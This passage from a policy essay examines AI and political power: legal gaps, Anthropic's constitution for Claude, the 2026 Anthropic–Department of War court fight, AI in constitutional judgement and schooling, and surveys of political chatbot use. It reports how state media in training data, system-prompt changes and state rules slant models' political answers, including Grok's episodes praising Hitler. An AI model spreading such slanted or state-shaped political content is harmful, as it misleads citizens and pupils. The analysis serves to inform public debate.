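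These rights are also weakest where an official's refusal matters most. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is more ambitious in principle because it calls for governments to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. But it leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, and was not in force by the start of 2026. Even if it takes effect, no international court would enforce it directly.

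### Developers' own rules

AI companies can train their models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even where no law requires it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, on how its model Claude should think and behave. The document argues, much as Davidson and his co-authors do, that such seizures have needed many people's help, and that Claude should refuse as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude must never assist the most extreme attempts. In less extreme cases, it should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly.

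This standard covers cases that a duty to obey the law would miss, such as a ruler who rewrites the law to stay in office. It also requires a private company's model to judge whether a government's actions are legitimate. The document limits this danger by asking Claude to decline to take part without deceiving anyone, sabotaging work, or resisting legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down.

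The larger weakness is that the rules are voluntary. Anthropic can rewrite them. The published document covers its general-purpose models but may not cover those it builds for specialised customers. A government can also buy from a company with looser rules, or train an open model to follow none.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to remove limits of this kind. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limits were purely contractual,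 as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

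On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that the Department's other suppliers would never have "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

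Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to the March court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the label is meant for adversaries who might sabotage government technology, and the government had never applied it to an American company.

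Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Department had made two designations under different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The presidential order, the ban on contractors and one designation | The other designation, under a 2018 law |
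| Was there a security risk? | No reasonable basis for the claim | "Ample support" for the claim |
| Did the government violate the constitution? | Yes, by punishing criticism and denying a fair process | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands, by 2 votes to 1 |

The California court found that the government rested its case for the designation entirely on a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it publicly. The court relied on what officials had said and done at the time, including their attempts to reach a contract with Anthropic just after calling it a threat. If software had made the decision and written the memo, that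 evidence might not have existed.

The Washington majority was much more deferential. It held that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

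The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now, and the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

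The government has a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. According to Lawfare, the government also feared that Anthropic might enforce its views through undisclosed limits built into the model. People who sympathise with Anthropic's two limits might object if a company banned uses they supported, such as investigating tax fraud.

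Anthropic's best reply is that the Department could simply have bought something else, as the company's lawyer told the appeals judges in May (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In its petition, Anthropic warns that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A government that can ruin any supplier for insisting on limits will soon have no suppliers that insist on them.

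Both arguments are right about different things. A company that refuses to sell to the government has no veto if others will sell the same thing, and the government can protect its independence by switching suppliers without punishing anyone. Its refusal would be a veto if it had the only adequate system. But when there are many suppliers, one company's refusal does little to restrain the government, so it is a poor substitute for refusals by soldiers and officials.

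Law-following AI would not have settled this dispute, because the Department was asking only for lawful uses. The disagreement was about whether the law is strict enough. Congress could settle that by banning or expressly allowing the two uses, and voters would then know whom to hold responsible.

### May AI interpret a constitution?

If AI agents must obey the constitution, some people will be tempted to let AI interpret it. Some evidence supports the idea. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a US Supreme Court advocate, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in 37 of the Court's cases, and it reached the same result as the justices in 27. The same year Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that language models could help judges find the ordinary meaning of legal words. A model could also give every citizen a cheap second opinion on whether an official has exceeded their powers.

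Agreeing with the justices shows skill at legal argument, but the outcome of the hardest constitutional cases depends on how a judge chooses to read the text. The law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden tested models on the questions behind the Supreme Court's recent decisions on abortion and race-conscious university admissions. The models' answers depended heavily on how the professors framed the request, and changed when they raised counterarguments. Whoever writes the instructions therefore makes much of the decision, for example by telling the model to follow the text's original meaning or to adapt it to modern conditions.

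Consistent answers wouldn't prove that a model was neutral. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions. The test ran for 30 days in September and October 2026. Pairs of configurations disagreed on whether an action was good or bad only about 4% of the time. All five gave positive average scores to the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to both Trump administrations. These were judgments of policy rather than law, but a constitutional court whose members always agreed along such lines would struggle to keep the losing side's trust. One of the two most divisive actions was the reshaping of the federal judiciary, which received scores across the full range, from the worst possible to the best.

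Vasilyev also found three changes in the chatbot services that shifted their judgments with little or no trace visible to users. A court that consulted such a system would at least need to keep to one version, publish the system's instructions and let both sides question its answer. Judges should still make the ruling, because the public knows who they are, can read their reasons and has lawful ways to change who sits on the court.

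## Schools: historical studies, classroom trials and national programmes

Most of the judges, soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, and most of the voters who might support them, attended schools that a government paid for and supervised. If AI did most paid work, some, but not all, of governments' reasons for funding schools would disappear.

### Why states built mass schooling

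*The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) compared 109 countries over 200 years and found that state-controlled primary schooling began almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to a primary school. This contradicts the common assumption that mass schooling came with democracy because poor parents used their votes to demand it. Parents' votes can still matter, since democracy did expand schooling in the minority of countries where most children lacked it.

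Employers' need for skilled workers explains some cases better. The Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asian countries in the 1950s expanded primary schools to support their plans for industry. But Prussia made schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, before it industrialised. England industrialised first but lagged behind the rest of Europe in primary education. Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, notes that most economic historians think early factories didn't need a skilled workforce.

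Schools could also help armies by preparing recruits and teaching them patriotism. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that wars between states help predict when governments reformed mass education. But France passed its national school law of 1833 in peacetime, and only about a quarter of Latin America's wars between 1810 and 1900 were between states.

Paglayan thinks that fear of the masses was another important motive. In peaceful times, most of the elite sees schools for the poor as a waste of money. A violent rebellion can change their minds by showing that ordinary people are more dangerous than they believed and that soldiers and police may fail to stop them. Schools offered a slower remedy by teaching children to respect authority before they were old enough to rebel. Frederick II of Prussia worried that country children who learned too much would leave for the cities to become clerks,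 and he wanted schools to keep them content in their villages. In 1754, after a series of peasant revolts, he approved plans similar to his 1763 school law. Historians often link that law to the Seven Years War, which began after he had approved the 1754 plans.

To test this idea, Paglayan collected primary enrolment figures for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. Twelve of them had a civil war under a non-democratic government. Just before the war, their schools enrolled an average of 20% of children aged 5 to 14. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than the trend in countries without a civil war would predict. The two groups had followed similar trends before the wars. Banking crises had no such effect, so governments weren't expanding schooling in response to just any crisis.

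After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded primary schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan compared what Chilean politicians argued before and after the war, and concluded that the war had persuaded them to improve the "moral character" of the masses, rather than to placate the rebellious provinces.

This evidence has limits, most of which Paglayan acknowledges. Countries that had civil wars may have changed in other ways over the next twenty years. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children, and proof that rulers wanted obedience doesn't show that schools produced it. Central control of schools also isn't a sign of dictatorship. Ansell and Lindvall (2013), in *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems*, found that between 1870 and 1939 liberal and social democratic governments centralised control in democracies, while conservatives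 and fascists did so in autocracies.

Elected politicians still respond to unrest by trying to change what schools teach. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, Education Next's review of Paglayan's later book, mentions one of the book's examples. After the 2020 Black Lives Matter demonstrations, President Trump set up a commission to promote patriotic education, and Republican state legislators restricted lessons about racism.

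### Schools in a state that doesn't need skilled workers

These explanations make different predictions about what governments would do with schools if AI did most of the work.

| Why the state pays for schools | Likely change if AI does most of the work |
|---|---|
| Employers need skilled workers | Less schooling, especially at the higher levels |
| The army needs capable, patriotic recruits | Less schooling, if machines replace soldiers |
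| Parents vote for schools | Little change while elections still work |
| Rulers fear disorder | Schooling continues but aims more at loyalty |

Most governments have had several of these motives at once. The earlier example of a ruler deciding whether to pay for a child's schooling left out obedience. To include it, again with invented numbers, suppose a loyal citizen is worth $40,000 to the ruler because she is less likely to rebel. The ruler can pay for a full education, which teaches skills and loyalty, or for a short course in loyalty alone. In the last two rows of the table, AI has taken over most jobs and made teaching cheaper.

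| Type of schooling | Cost | Extra tax | Value of loyalty | Ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full education, before AI | $120,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Loyalty only, before AI | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Full education, with AI | $60,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Loyalty only, with AI | $20,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Before AI, the ruler provides a full education, which also produces loyalty, but afterwards a short course in loyalty serves the ruler better. If AI took over jobs without making teaching cheaper, both kinds of school would lose money and the ruler would pay for neither.

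Parents' votes for a full education could change this result. To preserve that education, the votes would need to be worth more than $50,000 without cheaper teaching, but only a little over $10,000 with cheap AI teaching. AI tutors could therefore make it easier for a democracy to keep educating children whose work it doesn't need, but they could also give an autocracy a cheap way to teach loyalty and little else.

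A government can put more effort into teaching loyalty while it still needs workers. China, for example, still trains huge numbers of engineers, and its Patriotic Education Law took effect in 2024. Lavicka and Svensson (2026), in *Patriotic Education in China*, argue that under Xi Jinping patriotism has increasingly come to mean loyalty to the Communist Party.

### Do curricula change what people believe?

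The $40,000 figure is based on the assumption that lessons in loyalty work. The best evidence that they can comes from China, which introduced new politics textbooks in senior high schools between 2004 and 2010. The education ministry wanted pupils to form "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and each switch applied only to new pupils, so pupils in the same province who started a year apart could study different books for three years.

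Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They measured how attitudes changed from one year group to the next in provinces that had just switched curriculum, and compared this with the change between the same year groups in other provinces. This removes the effects of fixed differences between provinces and of nationwide shifts in opinion.

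Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more wary of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Most of these effects were between 0.1 and 0.2 SD. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* reports a larger effect of 0.25 SD on beliefs about democracy in China, while the figure for having parents in the Communist Party was 0.1 SD. On the median question, about 8% of the students who wouldn't otherwise have held the view the government wanted adopted it because of the new books.

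These students knew that the Party had approved their textbooks, and they could read other views online. They answered between one and four years into university, so the effects had outlasted their school exams. An open conversation with a chatbot has changed adults' views more, but researchers measured that effect immediately afterwards.

The government wanted the new books to increase support for protecting the environment, but support fell slightly. The students' political behaviour hardly changed, but they were less likely to own stocks and bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets.

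Peking University admits some of the best exam-takers in China, who may be unusually good at absorbing textbooks. *Family Matters* (2021) studied the same reform with a national survey and found that the textbooks changed the views only of people whose parents had worked for the government. If that is right, textbooks mostly strengthen beliefs that children bring from home. That would make them much less useful to a ruler, who has most to fear from families without government ties.

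From 2006, academic high schools in Taiwan taught the island's history separately from China's and gave it about twice as much time, to help pupils "grasp their Taiwanese roots". Hong and Lyu found in *Not Always a Panacea* that pupils who took the new course felt more Taiwanese but also more Chinese, which its designers hadn't intended. These pupils cared more about questions of identity and followed more news about both places, so the lessons seem to have made them more curious rather than persuaded them. The main sample had only 327 people, 59 of whom had taken the new course.

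An earlier Taiwanese reform may have worked better. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, found that junior high school textbooks introduced in 1997 made people more likely to call themselves only Taiwanese. But Hong and Lyu report that this result reverses when they compare a narrower range of year groups.

Democracies have had trouble using schools to change civic behaviour. Some American states require pupils to pass a civics test before they graduate, but *The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education* (Jung and Gopalan, 2023) found that these tests didn't raise turnout among young people. *Does Civic Education Improve Ethnic Tolerance?* (2026) found no improvement in ethnic tolerance, either from a new civics course in Singapore or in a large international survey of pupils.

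Lessons seem to change beliefs about facts more easily than religious or political views. When American states strengthened their teaching of evolution, pupils were more likely to accept evolution as adults and to work in the life sciences, according to EconPol Forum's *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?*. They didn't become less religious or change their political attitudes.

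Overall, curricula have modest effects that vary a lot with the pupil's family and the subject. An AI tutor could be more persuasive than a textbook, because it can answer a sceptical pupil's objections. Taiwanese pupils responded to one-sided lessons by looking for information elsewhere. An AI tutor could weaken that protection, because a pupil who takes her doubts back to the tutor may get the same account again.

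### Trials of AI tutoring

AI can help children learn. In 2024 Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran a randomised trial of a six-week after-school programme for secondary pupils in Edo State, Nigeria. The pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers guided the sessions. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who weren't in the programme. Some of that gain probably came from the extra lessons, because the comparison group received none.

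Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor carefully, with worked solutions to keep it accurate, and they tested students right after each lesson. Motivated Harvard students may also get more from such a tutor than an average 14-year-old would.

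Unrestricted help from AI can do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, another had a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor based on the same model but instructed to use hints from teachers and not to give away answers.

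| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer. They did worse in the exam but didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor's safeguards prevented this harm, but its users showed no clear gain in the exam, even though they had done far better in practice. A ministry that judged AI tutors by how well pupils did while using them could therefore buy software that taught pupils nothing.

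Some systems help a human tutor instead. Rose Wang and colleagues studied about 900 online tutors, who taught 1,800 American pupils, and gave a random half of the tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. In a British trial with 165 pupils, Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi had an AI model write messages for tutors to check. The tutors sent 76% of them with almost no changes. This suggests the messages were good, but a tutor who gets used to approving good messages may not notice an occasional slanted one.

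These trials covered subjects with agreed answers, and none measured whether pupils became better at judging political claims. The closest evidence comes from Matthias Stadler and colleagues (2024), who asked 91 German university students to find out whether the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe and to recommend what a friend should do. Those who used ChatGPT found the task less demanding than those who used Google, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The study was small and used an old model. Still, comparing sources that disagree is much of what citizens need to practise, and a chatbot that combines them into one answer does the comparing for the student.

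Researchers could adapt the Turkish design to civics. Pupils would practise evaluating political claims with or without AI, then all evaluate new ones without it. A follow-up some years later could show whether those who grew up with an AI tutor were better or worse at spotting its errors.

### National programmes

Governments haven't waited for such studies. In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a plan to bring the company's model Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. They promised tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each pupil. Such tutoring could do a lot of good in a country where many schools lack specialist teachers.

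Political control of such a system is also a serious concern in El Salvador. President Nayib Bukele won a second term in 2024 after judges chosen by his allies set aside a ban on consecutive terms, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits. That August he made an army captain education minister, and she told schools to check pupils' haircuts and insist on polite greetings. Bukele is popular mainly because he crushed the gangs that had terrorised the country, and this emphasis on discipline after years of violence resembles the cases Paglayan studied. Pupils and parents control neither the curriculum, which the government decides, nor the model, which xAI trains.

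Estonia planned its AI Leap programme more gradually. It was due to begin in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades, and would also train the 3,000 teachers taking part. A foundation set up by the state and private donors runs it. OpenAI was the first supplier to sign up, and the organisers also negotiated with its competitors. Most Estonian teenagers already used chatbots, so the organisers argued that schools should teach them to use AI well. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, has little influence over how an American company trains its models, but it can switch suppliers, and its voters can replace the government that chose the suppliers.

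China's programme is mainly about teaching children how AI works. Schools in Beijing have had to provide at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since autumn 2025. Under national guidelines issued in May 2025, primary pupils may not use open-ended generative AI on their own, and teachers may not let it replace their core work. This approach is stricter than El Salvador's or Estonia's and fits the Turkish findings rather well. The Chinese state also has much more control over the answers older pupils can get from Chinese models.

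A democracy can reverse course on AI in schools, as South Korea did in 2025. It introduced AI textbooks that March, after spending heavily on them. Teachers complained of technical faults and extra work, many parents worried about screen time, and only about a third of schools adopted them. In August the National Assembly removed their status as official textbooks, so schools could use them only as supplementary material. Schools still had their ordinary textbooks and teachers. Reversing such a programme would be much harder after a country had stopped training teachers.

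### How political content gets into a model

A government can influence a language model without contacting the company that makes it, because some of the text that models learn from comes from states. Hannah Waight and colleagues (2025) found large quantities of Chinese state media in open collections of Chinese-language training data, and commercial models had memorised its distinctive phrases at an unusually high rate. When the researchers trained an open model further on this material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English.

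State media is often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the companies that collect training data. This can increase state media's share of the data, and government censorship of critics increases it further. Pupils who ask an AI model questions in different languages may therefore learn different versions of the same event, even if nobody at the AI company intended this.

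Companies also shape models deliberately, through post-training and the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, the version of Grok on the social network X was praising Hitler. The company apologised and blamed a software change that had been live for 16 hours. Two months earlier, after what xAI called an unauthorised change, Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed both failures because they were bizarre and public. A mild slant in private history lessons would attract much less attention.

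State rules are the most direct route. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might incite subversion of the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content. They must also test their models on two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in the other, which covers topics such as China's political system and history. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether, which is also what a government would want from a teacher.

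The United States has taken a much more limited step. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under it, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which most people would want. But the order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so the government that defines neutrality has already said which side it considers biased.

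The order doesn't apply to schools, and companies can partly comply by disclosing a model's instructions. The order could still affect pupils, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. Americans can challenge such an order in court and vote for a president who would repeal it, while Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove their government's rules.

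### One model or many teachers

Nineteenth-century governments knew that teachers might not teach what they were told to. Paglayan describes the expensive system these governments built to prevent this: national curricula, approved textbooks, state training colleges, checks on teachers' morals, and inspectors. A government that set an AI tutor's instructions could get much of the same control over teaching by writing a paragraph of text.

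Suppose a ministry wants pupils to hear only its own account of a massacre by the army. Each pupil has five history teachers over their school years, and each teacher has a 10% chance of telling the class what really happened. If the teachers decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of pupils hear the truth and can tell their friends. If one AI model teaches everyone and follows the ministry's instructions, no pupil hears it in class. Real teachers are less independent than this because they share the same training and fear of losing their jobs, but even a few who speak up can reach many children.

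When teachers differ in what they teach, some can also mislead their pupils. In a national survey that Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer published in 2011, 13% of American high school biology teachers openly advocated creationism in class, and about 60% avoided taking a clear position. A good AI tutor would have given all their pupils an accurate account of evolution. It might also treat pupils more fairly than a teacher who dislikes their politics or religion.

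A single model is also easier to inspect. Parents can't sit in on every lesson, but the regular audits that Velez and colleagues suggest for chatbots would work on a school's AI tutor. These audits would protect pupils only if the government allowed them and the auditors received the same version as the schools. The software can also record every question a pupil asks, including those about the president, and pupils who know this may stop asking.

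Schools could get most of the educational benefit with less political risk by using models from several companies and publishing the instructions given to each. They could also use AI mainly for subjects such as maths and languages, and leave history and politics to people. *Does Civic Education Improve Ethnic Tolerance?* gives some support to this division. Of the conditions it examined, including the type of regime and the pupils' ethnic background, only a classroom where pupils could discuss issues openly made civics lessons better at increasing tolerance. A pupil who studies alone with an AI tutor has no classmates with whom to have such discussions.

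## Surveys: how citizens use AI in politics and what they want from it

Many adults already choose to ask chatbots about politics, but estimates of how many vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center, which found that up to 40% had used AI for election-related information.

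### Why the figures differ

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and chatbot use alone probably doesn't account for the higher figure. About half of US adults use chatbots, so 40% of all adults would be about four in five chatbot users, while Pew's figure implies about one in six. The 40% figure therefore probably reflects a broader definition of AI use, a sample with more AI users, or both.

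Small changes to a survey question can change the results substantially. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found in August 2025 that 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. The share who get news from chatbots could fairly be reported as either 9% or 25%. When Pew asked where people turn first for breaking news, only 1% named a chatbot, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 US adults, found three quite different figures by asking about different habits.

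| Survey | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | They go to a chatbot first to check election news | 4% |
| Van Green, October 2026 | They are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | They get information about the government from a chatbot every day | 11% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, May 2026 | They are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
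| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | They get information about the government from a chatbot at least weekly | 22% |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center, 2026 | They have used AI for election-related information | Up to 40% |

Pew's question probably misses some political use. Someone who asks a chatbot how tariffs have affected prices may not think of this as looking for election information. People who read an AI summary above their search results may not count that as using a chatbot, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults now see such summaries at least sometimes. Pew also finished its survey more than two weeks before election day, too early to count people who looked up their ballot at the last minute.

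The samples also differ. Pew draws its panel mainly from randomly chosen home addresses, while the May poll recruited registered voters through online advertisements and text messages, which may attract people who are more at ease with technology. AI is also making online surveys less reliable. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the new problems for pollsters. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. Such agents could badly distort a survey about how many people use AI.

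I would put deliberate use of chatbots to learn about an American election at around 8 to 15%. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* gives a similar range of 10 to 15%.

Britain had reached this level two years earlier. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people about the week before the 2024 general election, and found that 13% of eligible voters, or 32% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Anchor Change reported in *Voters are using AI to fact check* that the figure was one in five adults by the May 2026 elections. But the later figure also includes AI search services, so some of the increase may come from the wider definition.

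### Who asks, and what they ask

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. The figure was 21% among voters of colour and 12% among white voters. Among people who hadn't decided how to vote for Congress, 9% expected to use one, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. Chatbots may therefore reach a smaller share of the voters whose minds are easiest to change.

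Records of real conversations don't depend on people remembering and accurately reporting what they did. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined questions to Grok and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. Between 5% and 18% were political, Bode and Groome report, and people asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. These are shares of questions rather than of people, so one frequent user can count hundreds of times. Grok is also built into X, where people constantly discuss politics. Still, if most people want facts, errors in chatbots' answers about voting matter to more of them than which candidate a chatbot would recommend.

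Some voters do want help deciding whom to vote for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and asked it to compare the Senate candidates on issues such as immigration. He called it "a people pleaser". Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races that newspapers hardly cover, where voters have fewer other sources and the chatbot probably has less information to draw on.

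### Trust in AI, politicians and officials

Few Americans trust what chatbots tell them about the government, but few trust other sources much either. In the AP-NORC survey, only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for this information, the lowest share for any of 15 sources. The figure was 11% for federal agencies, 15% for the president, and 27% for public television and radio, the highest of all. However, more people thought that chatbots' answers were usually based on facts (16%) than thought the same of policymakers' decisions (10%).

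In the May poll, more than a third of voters thought candidates gave more accurate information about themselves than AI did, 14% thought the opposite, and another 36% said neither was accurate.

Results from other countries can be very different. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a series of surveys called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives. They took part online, so they probably used AI more than most people in their countries. Someone can also trust a chatbot to help with homework and recipes without trusting what it says about the government.

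Many Americans get information about the government from chatbots without trusting it much. More than one in five do so every week, three times as many as have much trust in it. The same is true of social media, which 42% use daily for this purpose and 12% trust. A survey that finds little trust in AI is therefore weak evidence that AI has little influence. People may check what they read, or they may forget where they read it.

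Trust in government can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to its performance. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Trust in an AI system run by those agencies would probably swing in the same way.

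### Advising, deciding, judging and governing

People are more willing to accept AI as an aid than as an authority. In the AP-NORC survey, 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, while 22% expected it to make this harder. But only 22% expected AI to make it easier to learn what is true about the government, and 34% expected it to make this harder.

A Pew survey from June 2025 found a similar division. About 70% of Americans thought AI should play some role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but 60% thought it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but the use that most people accept has already contributed to a disaster. The Dutch childcare affair began with software that chose which benefit claims to check.

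People's views of AI judges depend on the procedure as well as on who decides. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) described court cases to Americans and varied whether the judge was a person or an algorithm. People considered the human judge fairer, but they also considered a process fairer if it included a hearing and if they could understand the decision. These improvements could make up for much or all of the algorithm's disadvantage. British attitudes are similar. In a 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of a way to appeal against its decisions.

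Many people doubt that governments can write such laws well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of US adults don't trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% don't trust companies to manage it responsibly. Trust varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks.

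In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were opposed. In the university's 2019 survey, only 25% of Europeans were in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country.

Support for rule by AI probably didn't double in two years. The 2021 question also included a cut in the number of politicians, which is popular in many countries whatever replaces them. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and nobody who answered had lived under such a system or seen one fail. People can easily give such opinions and later change them. The answers are better evidence of frustration with parliaments than of whether people would accept an algorithm's decision to cut their pensions.

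### Does the threat of losing work change what people demand?

The hopeful view of redistribution in rich democracies, that politicians would share the gains from AI to win votes, assumes that displaced workers would demand a share. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, offers some of the most recent evidence. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. (Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.)

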